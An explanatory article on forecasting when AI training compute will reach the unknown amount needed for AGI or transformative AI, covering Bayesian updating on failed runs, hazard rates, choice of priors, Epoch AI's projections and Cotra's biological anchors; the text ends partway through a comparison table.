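# Forecasting when AI training reaches a required amount of compute, given no success so far

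## The question, and the terms it uses

Compute-based forecasting is a way of estimating when a very capable AI system will arrive. Developers train a modern AI model by running a learning program over a large body of data on thousands of chips. The amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, and models with more of it have generally been more capable. Some forecasters therefore assume that a very capable system will arrive when training compute passes the amount such a system needs. Nobody knows that amount, so these forecasters assign probabilities to a wide range of possible amounts, estimate how fast training compute will grow, and combine the two into a probability distribution over arrival dates.

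On the usual reading of the evidence, no record-breaking training run so far has produced the system in question. What should a forecaster who gave those runs some chance of success now believe about the date? The failures are a reason to expect a later date, because they rule out the lowest compute requirements. But developers have also covered more of the range of possible requirements, which suggests that success is closer. Both arguments are partly right, and basic probability theory shows how.

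### Units of compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (Filan, 2024) describes one such operation as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. Multiplying two lists of three numbers entry by entry and summing the results takes three multiplications and two additions, or five FLOP. Training a leading AI model takes more than 10^25 FLOP.

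Much of the public data on training compute comes from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute that maintains databases of AI models and hardware. Its figures usually cover only the final run that produces a model, not the experiments that led up to it. By this measure, a developer's newest model does not always use the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably used more on GPT-5 once experiments are included.

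An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, so a run of 2×10^27 FLOP would be two orders of magnitude larger. Forecasters measure compute in orders of magnitude because their uncertainty about the amount needed spans many of them.

Algorithms also improve, so a FLOP used this year achieves more than one used five years ago. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a stated base year. Epoch AI estimates that gain at about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. At the central rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP two years after the base year amounts to 9×10^26 FLOP of effective compute. The range gives 4×10^26 to 3.6×10^27, so after two years the uncertainty about algorithms is almost an order of magnitude.

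### Two meanings of "compute threshold"

People use the phrase "compute threshold" for two things that call for different reasoning.

A fixed threshold is a number of FLOP that somebody has picked, such as the 10^25 FLOP that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Forecasts about such thresholds concern only growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data with an estimated compute above 10^26 FLOP. It projects that about 10 notable models will have passed that mark by the start of 2027 in a conservative scenario, 30 in the median one and 80 in an aggressive one. The scenarios differ in how much developers invest in the largest run, how many models they release and how many of those come close to the largest. Because the threshold was already known,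 each month without a crossing before Grok-3 was evidence only about factors like these.

A compute requirement is the unknown amount of effective compute at which a training run would produce the AI system being forecast. If a run of 10^26 FLOP does not produce the system, the requirement is probably higher than that, even if compute has grown exactly as expected.

Suppose that in 2020 two forecasters predicted that the first training run above 10^26 FLOP would come in early 2025, and one of them also gave even odds that such a run would be enough for the system in question. Grok-3 would have proved both right about the run, and the forecaster who predicted only that would have had nothing to revise. But because Grok-3 was not the system in question, the one who also gave the odds would have had to move a good deal of probability towards higher compute requirements and later dates for that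 system.

### What one failed run teaches

The distribution that a forecaster holds before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the one that results from taking the evidence into account is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. Writing R for the requirement and r for one of its possible values:

P(R = r | failure) = P(failure | R = r) × P(R = r) / P(failure)

The formula multiplies the prior probability of each possible value by the probability of the failure given that value, then divides by the sum of these products so that the results add up to one.

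In a toy case, the requirement can be only 10^24, 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP, and the forecaster gives each value a prior probability of one third. A run succeeds whenever its compute reaches the requirement. A developer then completes a run of 10^25 FLOP, and it fails.

| Requirement | Prior | Chance that a run of 10^25 FLOP fails | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
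| 10^26 FLOP | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The products add up to 2/3, the overall probability of failure, and dividing each product by 2/3 gives the last column. The failure has ruled out the lowest value, and the other two values each gain half of its probability.

The third column holds only zeros and ones because of the assumption that enough compute always brings success. Updating in this way is called truncation. A forecaster who thinks a run can fail despite having enough compute, say because the developer used the wrong training method, would make a soft update, which lowers the probability of 10^24 but not to zero.

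Suppose a second developer then completes a run of 5×10^25 FLOP, which also fails. Nothing in the table changes, because this failure was certain under both remaining values. Under truncation, the update depends only on how much of the prior probability the largest run has ruled out, so a hundred more failures at or below that run's size would add nothing.

### Survival and hazard

Two more quantities describe how the prospects change as compute grows. The survival probability is the chance of no success up to a given point, judged in advance. In the toy case it is 2/3 at 10^25 FLOP, 1/3 at 10^27, and zero from 10^28 on. The hazard rate is the chance of success in the next small step, given no success before it. The toy case has only three possible values for the required compute, so the hazard is above zero only at those values. It is 1/3 at 10^24, 1/2 at 10^26 if 10^24 fails, and 1 at 10^28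 if both fail.

In this example, the failure makes success by a fixed amount of compute less likely but success at the next step more likely, which resolves the disagreement between the two intuitions about failure. Before any run, the probability that 10^26 FLOP would be enough was 2/3. After the failure at 10^25, it is 1/2. The forecaster should therefore be more pessimistic about success by 10^26 and, if the expected growth of compute has not changed, about success by any given date. But the next step that could succeed now has a 1/2 chance, up from 1/3 for the first step.

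The pessimistic half of this holds for any prior. Let F(x) be the prior probability that the requirement is at most x. After a failure at a, the probability that the requirement is at most some larger amount b becomes (F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a)), which can never exceed F(b). The optimistic half depends on the shape of the prior. A forecaster who had put 60% on 10^24, 10% on 10^26 and 30% on 10^28 would start with a hazard of 60%, which would fall to 25% at the next value after the first failure (10% out of the remaining 40%). For this forecaster, failure is bad news by both measures. Much of the disagreement over what to infer from failed runs is therefore about the shape of the prior.

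Real forecasts spread the prior over a continuous range, often with a lognormal distribution. A quantity is lognormally distributed when its logarithm follows a normal (bell) curve. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the requirement has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2. The requirement is then as likely to be above 10^28 FLOP as below it, and has about a 68% chance of being between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. The curve is symmetric in orders of magnitude, so a requirement a hundred times larger than the median is as plausible as one a hundred times smaller.

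### What counts as success

All of this assumes that one can tell a failed training run from a successful one, which depends on the target. The forecasts use two targets. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people. Transformative AI is AI whose effects rival those of the industrial revolution. Researchers could in principle check for AGI soon after training by giving the system tasks, but whether AI is transformative depends on what happens once people use it. A run could therefore produce transformative AI and look like a failure for years, until the effects appeared, and a forecaster who counted it as a failure in the meantime would wrongly update the forecast.

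Definitions of AGI also differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the forecasters' definition because the system must outperform people, not just match them. But it is looser in requiring only "most" work rather than "virtually any" task, which allows large gaps in what the system can do.

The difference has mattered in practice since September 3, 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company said Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and that its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." In the description of *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), executives say more cautiously that this "could" be the moment. Whether Astra deserves the label is disputed,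 and the answer reverses the forecasting method's inference. In the toy case, if the 10^25 FLOP run counts as a failure, 10^26 and 10^28 each get half the probability. If it counts as a success, 10^24 gets all of it, and there is no future date left to forecast.

So each target has its own requirement and needs its own prior. One run can be a success for the first target but a failure for the second, so "no success so far" is ambiguous until the forecaster specifies the target.

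### The largest training run in 2026

The size of the largest training run determines how much of the prior the failures so far have tested. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, on a summary page that also includes polling data from July 2026. That is about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude.

"Known" is an important qualification, because papers and company announcements often do not state training compute directly. The database then relies on estimates, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, but the newest models often have no estimate either. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. All 35 systems with openly available weights had a compute figure, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed model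 from 2026 in the sample. Costa selected the systems for an audit and did not try to list every release, so the proportions do not describe the whole industry. But the leading companies keep their strongest models closed, so a training run larger than Grok 4's would most likely be among the missing values. Grok 4 came out in 2025, and Epoch estimates that the compute of leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so it would be surprising if no developer had passed it since.

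There are some indications that one has. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes a figure of 1.3×10^27 FLOP to "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model. This is an outsider's estimate. Astra is another candidate. In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, Brockman called it OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. Calculating the run's total compute also requires the speed of the chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI treats two to nine months as the plausible range for large runs. If 100,000 chips each sustained 10^15 operations per second, a round number assumed for illustration, the run would use about 5×10^26 FLOP in two months or 2.3×10^27 in nine. Astra may therefore have used roughly as much compute as Grok 4 or several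 times more.

A reasonable working figure for the largest training run with a published estimate from Epoch is 5×10^26 FLOP, though the true record could plausibly be between 10^27 and 3×10^27. This gap affects the forecasts only modestly. Ignoring gains from algorithms, under the lognormal prior with a median of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, a failure at 5×10^26 rules out requirements that held 26% of the prior probability, and a failure at 1.3×10^27 rules out 33%.

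## From a compute threshold to a calendar date

The size of the largest training run gives a forecaster a starting point. Turning a requirement into a date also takes an estimate of how fast effective compute grows, which forecasters usually build from three factors:

E(t) = S(t) × H(t) × A(t)

Here S(t) is what a developer spends on compute for the largest run in year t, H(t) is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and A(t) is the gain from better algorithms since the base year. If a developer spends $100 million on a run and a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP (a round number), the run takes 10^26 physical FLOP, and multiplying by A(t) gives the effective compute, E(t). The forecast date is the first year in which E(t) reaches the requirement.

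Some forecasters start from the purchase price of the chips instead of the cost of the run, so they need a fourth factor, the length of the run.

Growth rates multiply. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, FLOP per dollar 1.35-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about tenfold, or one order of magnitude a year. Let g be the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year, R the requirement and E₀ today's effective compute. The wait is then:

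T = (log10 R − log10 E₀) / g

If training compute is four orders of magnitude below the threshold, reaching it takes four years at a growth rate of one order of magnitude a year and eight years at half that rate.

When the requirement is unknown, the forecaster repeats this for each value in the prior. The probability of having enough compute by year t is F(E(t)), the prior probability that the requirement is at most that year's effective compute. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model combines the same inputs (investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and a distribution over requirements).

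### Uncertain growth

Suppose the forecaster is sure the gap is four orders of magnitude but thinks growth could be anywhere from half an order to one order a year. The date is then four to eight years away. If the gap could also be anywhere from three to five orders, the range widens to between three and ten years. A drop in the growth rate delays the date by more than an equal rise brings it forward. For example, at the middle rate of 0.75 orders a year, a gap of four orders closes in 5.3 years, which is 1.3 years after the earliest date but 2.7 years before the latest.

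Forecast error grows more slowly when the uncertainty comes from year-to-year variation in growth than when it comes from a wrong estimate of the average rate. Suppose growth averages one order of magnitude a year. If each year's figure varies independently by about 0.25 orders of magnitude, good and bad years partly cancel, and the typical error after four years is half an order of magnitude, or about six months. If the forecaster's average is itself wrong by 0.25, the error after four years is a full order of magnitude, and it keeps growing in proportion to time. A forecast over decades therefore depends heavily on the average rate.

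### Forecasts for fixed thresholds

When the threshold is fixed, the required compute is known, so such forecasts show how well people can predict growth alone. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many released models will exceed various amounts of training compute by the end of each year to 2028.

They start with all the compute used for AI work and assume it grows by a median of 4.1-fold a year. This figure combines the 6.3-fold yearly growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023 with a separate forecast of 3.4-fold, which they weight three times as heavily. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. Then they divide that share among models by size. In past years, models within one order of magnitude of the largest took about 90% of training compute, and each size class took about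 a tenth as much as the class ten times larger. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's total. Finally, they draw models at random from each size class until its compute runs out, and repeat the procedure a thousand times.

They forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165), and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (median 81). These 90% intervals reflect uncertainty about growth and about how developers divide their compute. The upper bound of each is about three times the lower bound, even though the forecast covers less than four years.

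Kumar and Manning also ran the model for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside its 90% interval. In 2023, four AI models exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the model gave a median of four and a range of zero to five. They had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so the end of 2024 is a better test. For that date, the model gave 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI had counted 24, though Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest run to the known value.

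Epoch AI's projections, published a month later, start from the largest run instead of the total. Investment in its hardware grows about threefold a year in the median scenario, price-performance about 1.3-fold, and the length of the run by about 13% at first. Together these roughly continue the historical trend of 4.6-fold growth a year. The model then spreads other runs below the largest one according to the historical pattern. The two forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP compare as follows:

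| End of year | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | over 200 |

The two forecasts are close for the first two years and then diverge. Both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their early agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

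By April 2025, there were about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. Two of them were also above 10^26, a threshold that Grok-3 had been the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass two months earlier. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace, the total above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, which is higher than Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 45 but inside their interval of 32 to 64.

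A count for 2026 would be harder to interpret, because Costa's audit found no compute figure for any closed 2026 model in its sample. The limited evidence fits the forecasts. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is two models above 10^27 FLOP, with a range of zero to five, and the previous section named two candidates, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Both forecasts also imply a date for the first training run above 10^28 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median count of models above that threshold is zero at the end of 2027 and three at the end of 2028. Epoch AI puts the first such model in 2028 in its median scenario, 2027 in its aggressive one and 2029 in its conservative one. The lognormal prior in the previous section had a median requirement of 10^28 FLOP, so a forecaster who used it and ignored algorithmic progress would expect training runs to have covered half of its probability by about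 2028.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to forecast when AI training will reach an unknown compute requirement is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the algorithms of 2020, based on comparisons with the human brain and its evolution. Because it was unclear which comparison was right, Cotra used six and gave each a weight.

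Two of the anchors count compute directly. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, or 10^9 seconds. Cotra thought machine learning would be less efficient than a child's learning, so this "lifetime" anchor multiplies the figure by a factor with a median of about a thousand and a long upper tail. For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated that animal nervous systems had together performed about 10^25 FLOP per second for 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP in total.

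The other four use the formula

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value for the first factor was 10^16, ten times the figure for the brain. The second factor, the "horizon length", is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while learning to master a new skill might take months per example. Cotra called horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty and divided it into short (up to about 17 minutes), medium (up to about 12 days) and long (up to about 32 years) ranges. The number of data points depends on the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The genome anchor assumes a model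 with about 7.5×10^8 parameters, as many as the human genome has bytes.

The weights below are from Cotra's report, and the medians from Epoch AI's summary of it.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
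| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Each anchor is a wide distribution, and the overall prior is the weighted sum of the anchors. Their medians span 13 orders of magnitude. The three lowest anchors have 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight brings the total to 50%. Ignoring the overlap between the distributions, the overall median is therefore close to the medium-horizon anchor's median of 3×10^34 FLOP. For the remaining 10% of the weight, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

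Some of this prior fell on amounts of compute that companies could already afford. Cotra argued that if such amounts were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model by then, or at least one with a massive economic impact. The largest training run in the comparison, at about 10^23 FLOP, was for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra set the probability of any lower requirement to roughly zero and did not change the probabilities of requirements above 10^27 FLOP. Between those two points, the reduction weakened steadily with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of 10^25 FLOP would keep about half of its probability. Cotra then rescaled each distribution.

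This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of any other's. Cotra took the loss into account when choosing the weights, which is part of why the lifetime anchor got a weight of only 5%. Below 10^23 FLOP, the procedure truncates the distribution. Nobody had trained a model with anything near 10^26 FLOP by 2020, so above 10^23 FLOP Cotra was relying on the absence of runs that companies could have paid for. That absence is informative only to the extent that companies would have recognised the opportunity.

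To convert compute requirements into dates, Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra also assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, with a limit on the total gain from each. According to Epoch AI's summary, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

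### Which input went wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post-mortem on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that this median was about twenty years too late. He bases this on a comparison with more recent forecasts, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and with growth since 2020, not on any agreed arrival of transformative AI.

On that second comparison, Cotra did well on spending and the price of compute, but badly on algorithms. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, while Alexander, citing Epoch AI, gives a figure of 200%, or a threefold gain. Cotra's main source, a study of image classifiers, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark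 but not for a transformative task. Later work found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and that matching an old image classifier is an easy one. Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

A rough calculation shows how much it mattered. Take Cotra's median requirement of 3×10^34 FLOP, start from Grok 4's 5×10^26 physical FLOP in 2025, and apply the algorithmic gains since 2020:

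| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in physical compute per year | Effective compute in 2025 (FLOP) | Wait from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 1.9-fold (Cotra) | 2×10^27 | 18 years |
| 3-fold | 1.9-fold (Cotra) | 1.2×10^29 | 7 years |
| 3-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.2×10^29 | 5 years |

The first row gives a date around 2043, and Cotra's limits on spending and efficiency gains would push it later, towards the published median. Changing only the algorithmic rate cuts the wait by 11 years. Changing only the growth in physical compute to 3.6-fold, the rate Astral Codex Ten uses, would cut it by about seven and a half years. The algorithmic rate has the larger effect because it also applies to the five years that have already passed. The last row is close to a more careful result that Alexander cites. John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's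 model and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

The anchors drew most of the criticism in 2020 but turned out to matter less. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and Alexander reports that keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also objected that the model treated the growth rates as fixed numbers when they should have been distributions. The wide spread of dates therefore came almost entirely from uncertainty about how much compute was required. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. If Cotra had allowed even a modest chance of threefold algorithmic progress, the model would have given the early dates considerably more probability.

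### How fast effective compute grows in 2026

The fivefold yearly growth in the compute of leading language models comes partly from longer runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that this should stop soon, because beyond a certain length a developer with a fixed end date gains more by starting later with better chips and algorithms than by training for longer. Suppose each run uses the chips and algorithms available when it starts, and progress in them multiplies the value of a day's training by e^k each year. A run of L years that ends on a fixed date then yields effective compute proportional to L × e^(−kL), which is greatest when L = 1/k. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, k is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

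On current trends, the largest runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, physical compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. With threefold annual algorithmic progress, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude would then take 3.9 years instead of 3.4. Developers could avoid this delay by adding chips faster.

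*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, slightly above Epoch AI's threefold. It bases this on how the length of task a model can complete rises with training compute, comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Combined with fivefold annual growth in physical compute, the two estimates imply that effective compute grows 15- to 18-fold a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

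In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss tends to fall predictably as effective compute rises, so how fast it falls indirectly measures how fast effective compute is growing.

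In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Ajeya Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They compared 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

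Taken literally, this implies that growth in effective compute has risen from about one order of magnitude a year to seven, if each order of magnitude lowers the loss by the same amount. A gap of four orders would then close in seven months. Each further order of magnitude usually lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the implied acceleration would be even greater.

A more ordinary explanation is that the steep section is mostly OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described Spud, the model that ended this period, as the combined result of two years of research, and it appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. If so, the fair comparison is with the average over the whole period. At METR's rates, the loss fell by about 0.09 from 2022 through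 2025 and by about 0.12 from February to November 2026. That averages a little over 0.04 a year, or about twice the earlier rate. This seems the safer figure until the fast decline has lasted longer than a catch-up could explain. However, the catch-up explanation covers only OpenAI, while the forecast depends on the largest effective compute at any company.

A forecaster who measures progress by loss alone can also miss gains in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from the outcomes of its attempts at tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example from OpenAI's data. GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were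 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that effective compute will be growing by one to two orders of magnitude a year in late 2026. The lower end comes from the longer trends and the upper end from the averaged loss record.

### Faster growth with the same requirement

This evidence about growth changes the forecast date, but not how much compute a very capable system needs. The prior sets the chance of success per order of magnitude of compute, so the chance in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude developers cover that year.

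This example uses the lognormal prior from the previous section, with a median of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and assumes that every run up to 5×10^26 FLOP has failed. It measures effective compute relative to today's algorithms, so effective and physical compute start out equal. The chance of success within the next order of magnitude is about 25%. If developers take two years to cover that order of magnitude, the chance of success within one year is about 12%. If they take one year, it is 25%, and if they take six months, it is about 51%, because they cover two orders of magnitude in the year. The median wait in these three cases is about four years, two years and one year, respectively.

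Learning that growth was faster in the past has a weaker effect. In the table of corrected growth rates, threefold algorithmic progress put effective compute in 2025 about 1.8 orders of magnitude higher than Cotra's rate did, so the same failed runs rule out requirements up to 1.8 orders of magnitude higher. This removes little probability from Cotra's prior, since few of the anchors reach that low, but a good deal from the lognormal prior, now measured with 2020 algorithms. Under the lognormal prior, the median distance still to go shrinks only from about 1.6 orders of magnitude to 1.0, because the failures raise the likely requirement by most of the increase in effective compute.

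## Lognormal priors and the alternatives

The examples so far use a lognormal prior over the compute requirement. Other priors with the same median can lead to very different forecasts after the same failures.

### Why forecasters choose a lognormal

JMP's *Failure Distributions for ALT Designs*, a page in the manual for a statistics program, gives the two usual reasons for using a lognormal distribution. The distribution suits data that range over several powers of ten, and it approximates the product of many small independent factors.

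The first reason clearly applies to compute requirements. A forecaster who thinks the requirement could be 10^26 or 10^30 FLOP cannot sensibly use a normal distribution for the number of FLOP itself. A normal distribution centred on 10^28 with a standard deviation of 10^30 would put almost half its probability on negative amounts. Using a normal distribution for the logarithm of the number of FLOP avoids this.

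The second reason is the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, and multiplying factors adds their logarithms, so the product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal. If four independent factors each have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, their product has a standard deviation of two orders (the square root of four), as in the running example.

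Actual estimates of the required compute have few factors, and these are often linked. Cotra gave the number of parameters the same distribution as the model's FLOP per second, shifted down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, and assumed that the number of training examples grows roughly as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore needs about 63 times the training compute (10^1.8). Because the factors are few and linked, the central limit theorem only loosely supports using a lognormal, which is mainly a convenient approximation.

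### A lognormal over compute or over years

Some forecasters put a lognormal prior on the compute requirement, and others put it on the waiting time in years. The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about a long series of failures.

When effective compute grows at a constant exponential rate, the time until it reaches the required amount is proportional to the remaining gap in orders of magnitude. If the requirement is lognormally distributed, its logarithm is normally distributed, and so is the arrival date. Cotra's forecast relied on roughly this kind of growth.

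The hazard of a normal distribution never stops rising. In the running example, with a median of 10^28 FLOP and failure up to 5×10^26, the chance of success in the next order of magnitude is 25%. With each further order of magnitude of failure, the chance of success in the next one rises to 35%, then 46%, then 55%. The median remaining gap would be 0.8 orders of magnitude after failures up to 10^30 FLOP, and less than 0.6 after failures up to 10^32. A forecaster who keeps this prior will therefore expect a smaller remaining gap after each failure.

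With a lognormal prior over the wait in years, the hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. Suppose the median wait is 60 years and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 1, which gives about a 68% chance that the wait is between 22 and 163 years. The hazard peaks at 1.4% a year around year 37 and falls to 0.8% by year 200. By then, most of the remaining probability is on waits of several centuries.

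A lognormal over compute and a lognormal over years can agree only if growth slows a great deal. Suppose compute rose tenfold each time the number of years since the start of research doubled. The logarithm of compute would then rise in proportion to the logarithm of time, and a lognormal over compute would produce a lognormal over years. At that rate, the tenfold increase starting in year 10 would take 10 years, and the one starting in year 40 would take 40. Developers have recently been adding about one order of magnitude of effective compute every year, and while that lasts, a lognormal over compute translates into a normal distribution over dates.

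### The main rivals

In the table below, S(t) is the survival probability after t years, m is the median, and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal curve. The same formulas work for compute if t is measured in FLOP instead of years.

| Prior | S(t) | Hazard | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 − Φ((t − m)/s) | Always rises | The date is near m, give or take s |
| Lognormal | 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ) | Rises, then falls | Many factors multiply |
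| Exponential | e^(−kt) | Constant, k | Success has a known, fixed rate |
| Shifted Pareto | (c/(c + t))^α | Always falls, α/(c + t) | Success has a fixed but unknown rate |
| Log-uniform | ln(b/t)/ln(b/a) for t from a to b | Falls, then rises without limit near b | Every order of magnitude between a and b is equally likely |
| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + (t/m)^β) | Rises, then falls, if β is above 1 | Like the lognormal, with heavier tails |
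| Gamma | e^(−λt) × the sum of (λt)^i/i! for i from 0 to n − 1 | Rises towards λ, if n is above 1 | Success takes n steps in a row, each with rate λ |

*The Lindy effect* (2012), a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, gives examples of rising, constant and falling hazards. People's risk of death rises with age, a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay at any time, and the hazard for technologies with Pareto lifetimes is inversely proportional to their age.

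The ordinary Pareto distribution starts at a minimum value above zero. Adding the constant c shifts it so that success is possible from the beginning. When α and β are both 1, the shifted Pareto and the log-logistic are the same distribution. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses beta-geometric distributions, which are the shifted Pareto's counterpart for separate attempts.

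The choice of distribution family also affects how analysts summarise expert opinion. In a large survey of AI researchers, respondents gave three year-probability pairs for each milestone. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that turning these pairs into a curve requires judgement, because analysts must fit a continuous distribution to each response. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, used the gamma distribution in 2022. The three points constrain the curve little beyond their range, so the late tail depends heavily on which family the analyst chooses.

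### Seventy years without success

Historians usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, which makes the field 70 years old in 2026. Suppose four hypothetical forecasters in 1956 all gave AGI even odds of arriving within 60 years, but used different priors. All four then see 70 years pass without AGI.

The survival probability at 70 years is what remains of each prior. The new median is the time t at which half of that remainder is left:

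S(t) = S(70) / 2

For the normal prior, with a standard deviation of 25 years, 70 years is 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, so 34.5% of the probability lies beyond it. Half of this, 17.2%, lies beyond 84 years, which is 0.945 standard deviations above the mean, so the median remaining wait is 14 years.

For the exponential, the probability halves every 60 years regardless of the starting point, so the remaining wait is still 60 years.

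For the lognormal with σ = 1, ln(70/60) is 0.154, which leaves 43.9% of the probability beyond 70 years. Half of this lies beyond 0.774, which corresponds to 60 × e^0.774 = 130 years, so the median remaining wait is also 60 years.

For the shifted Pareto, with survival 60/(60 + t), the probability remaining at t = 70 is 60/130, or 46.2%. Survival falls to half of that, 60/260, at t = 200, so the median remaining wait is 130 years.

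| Prior with a median of 60 years | S(70) | New median, from 1956 | Median remaining wait | Chance of success in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 25) | 34.5% | 84 years | 14 years | 39% |
| Exponential | 44.5% | 130 years | 60 years | 11% |
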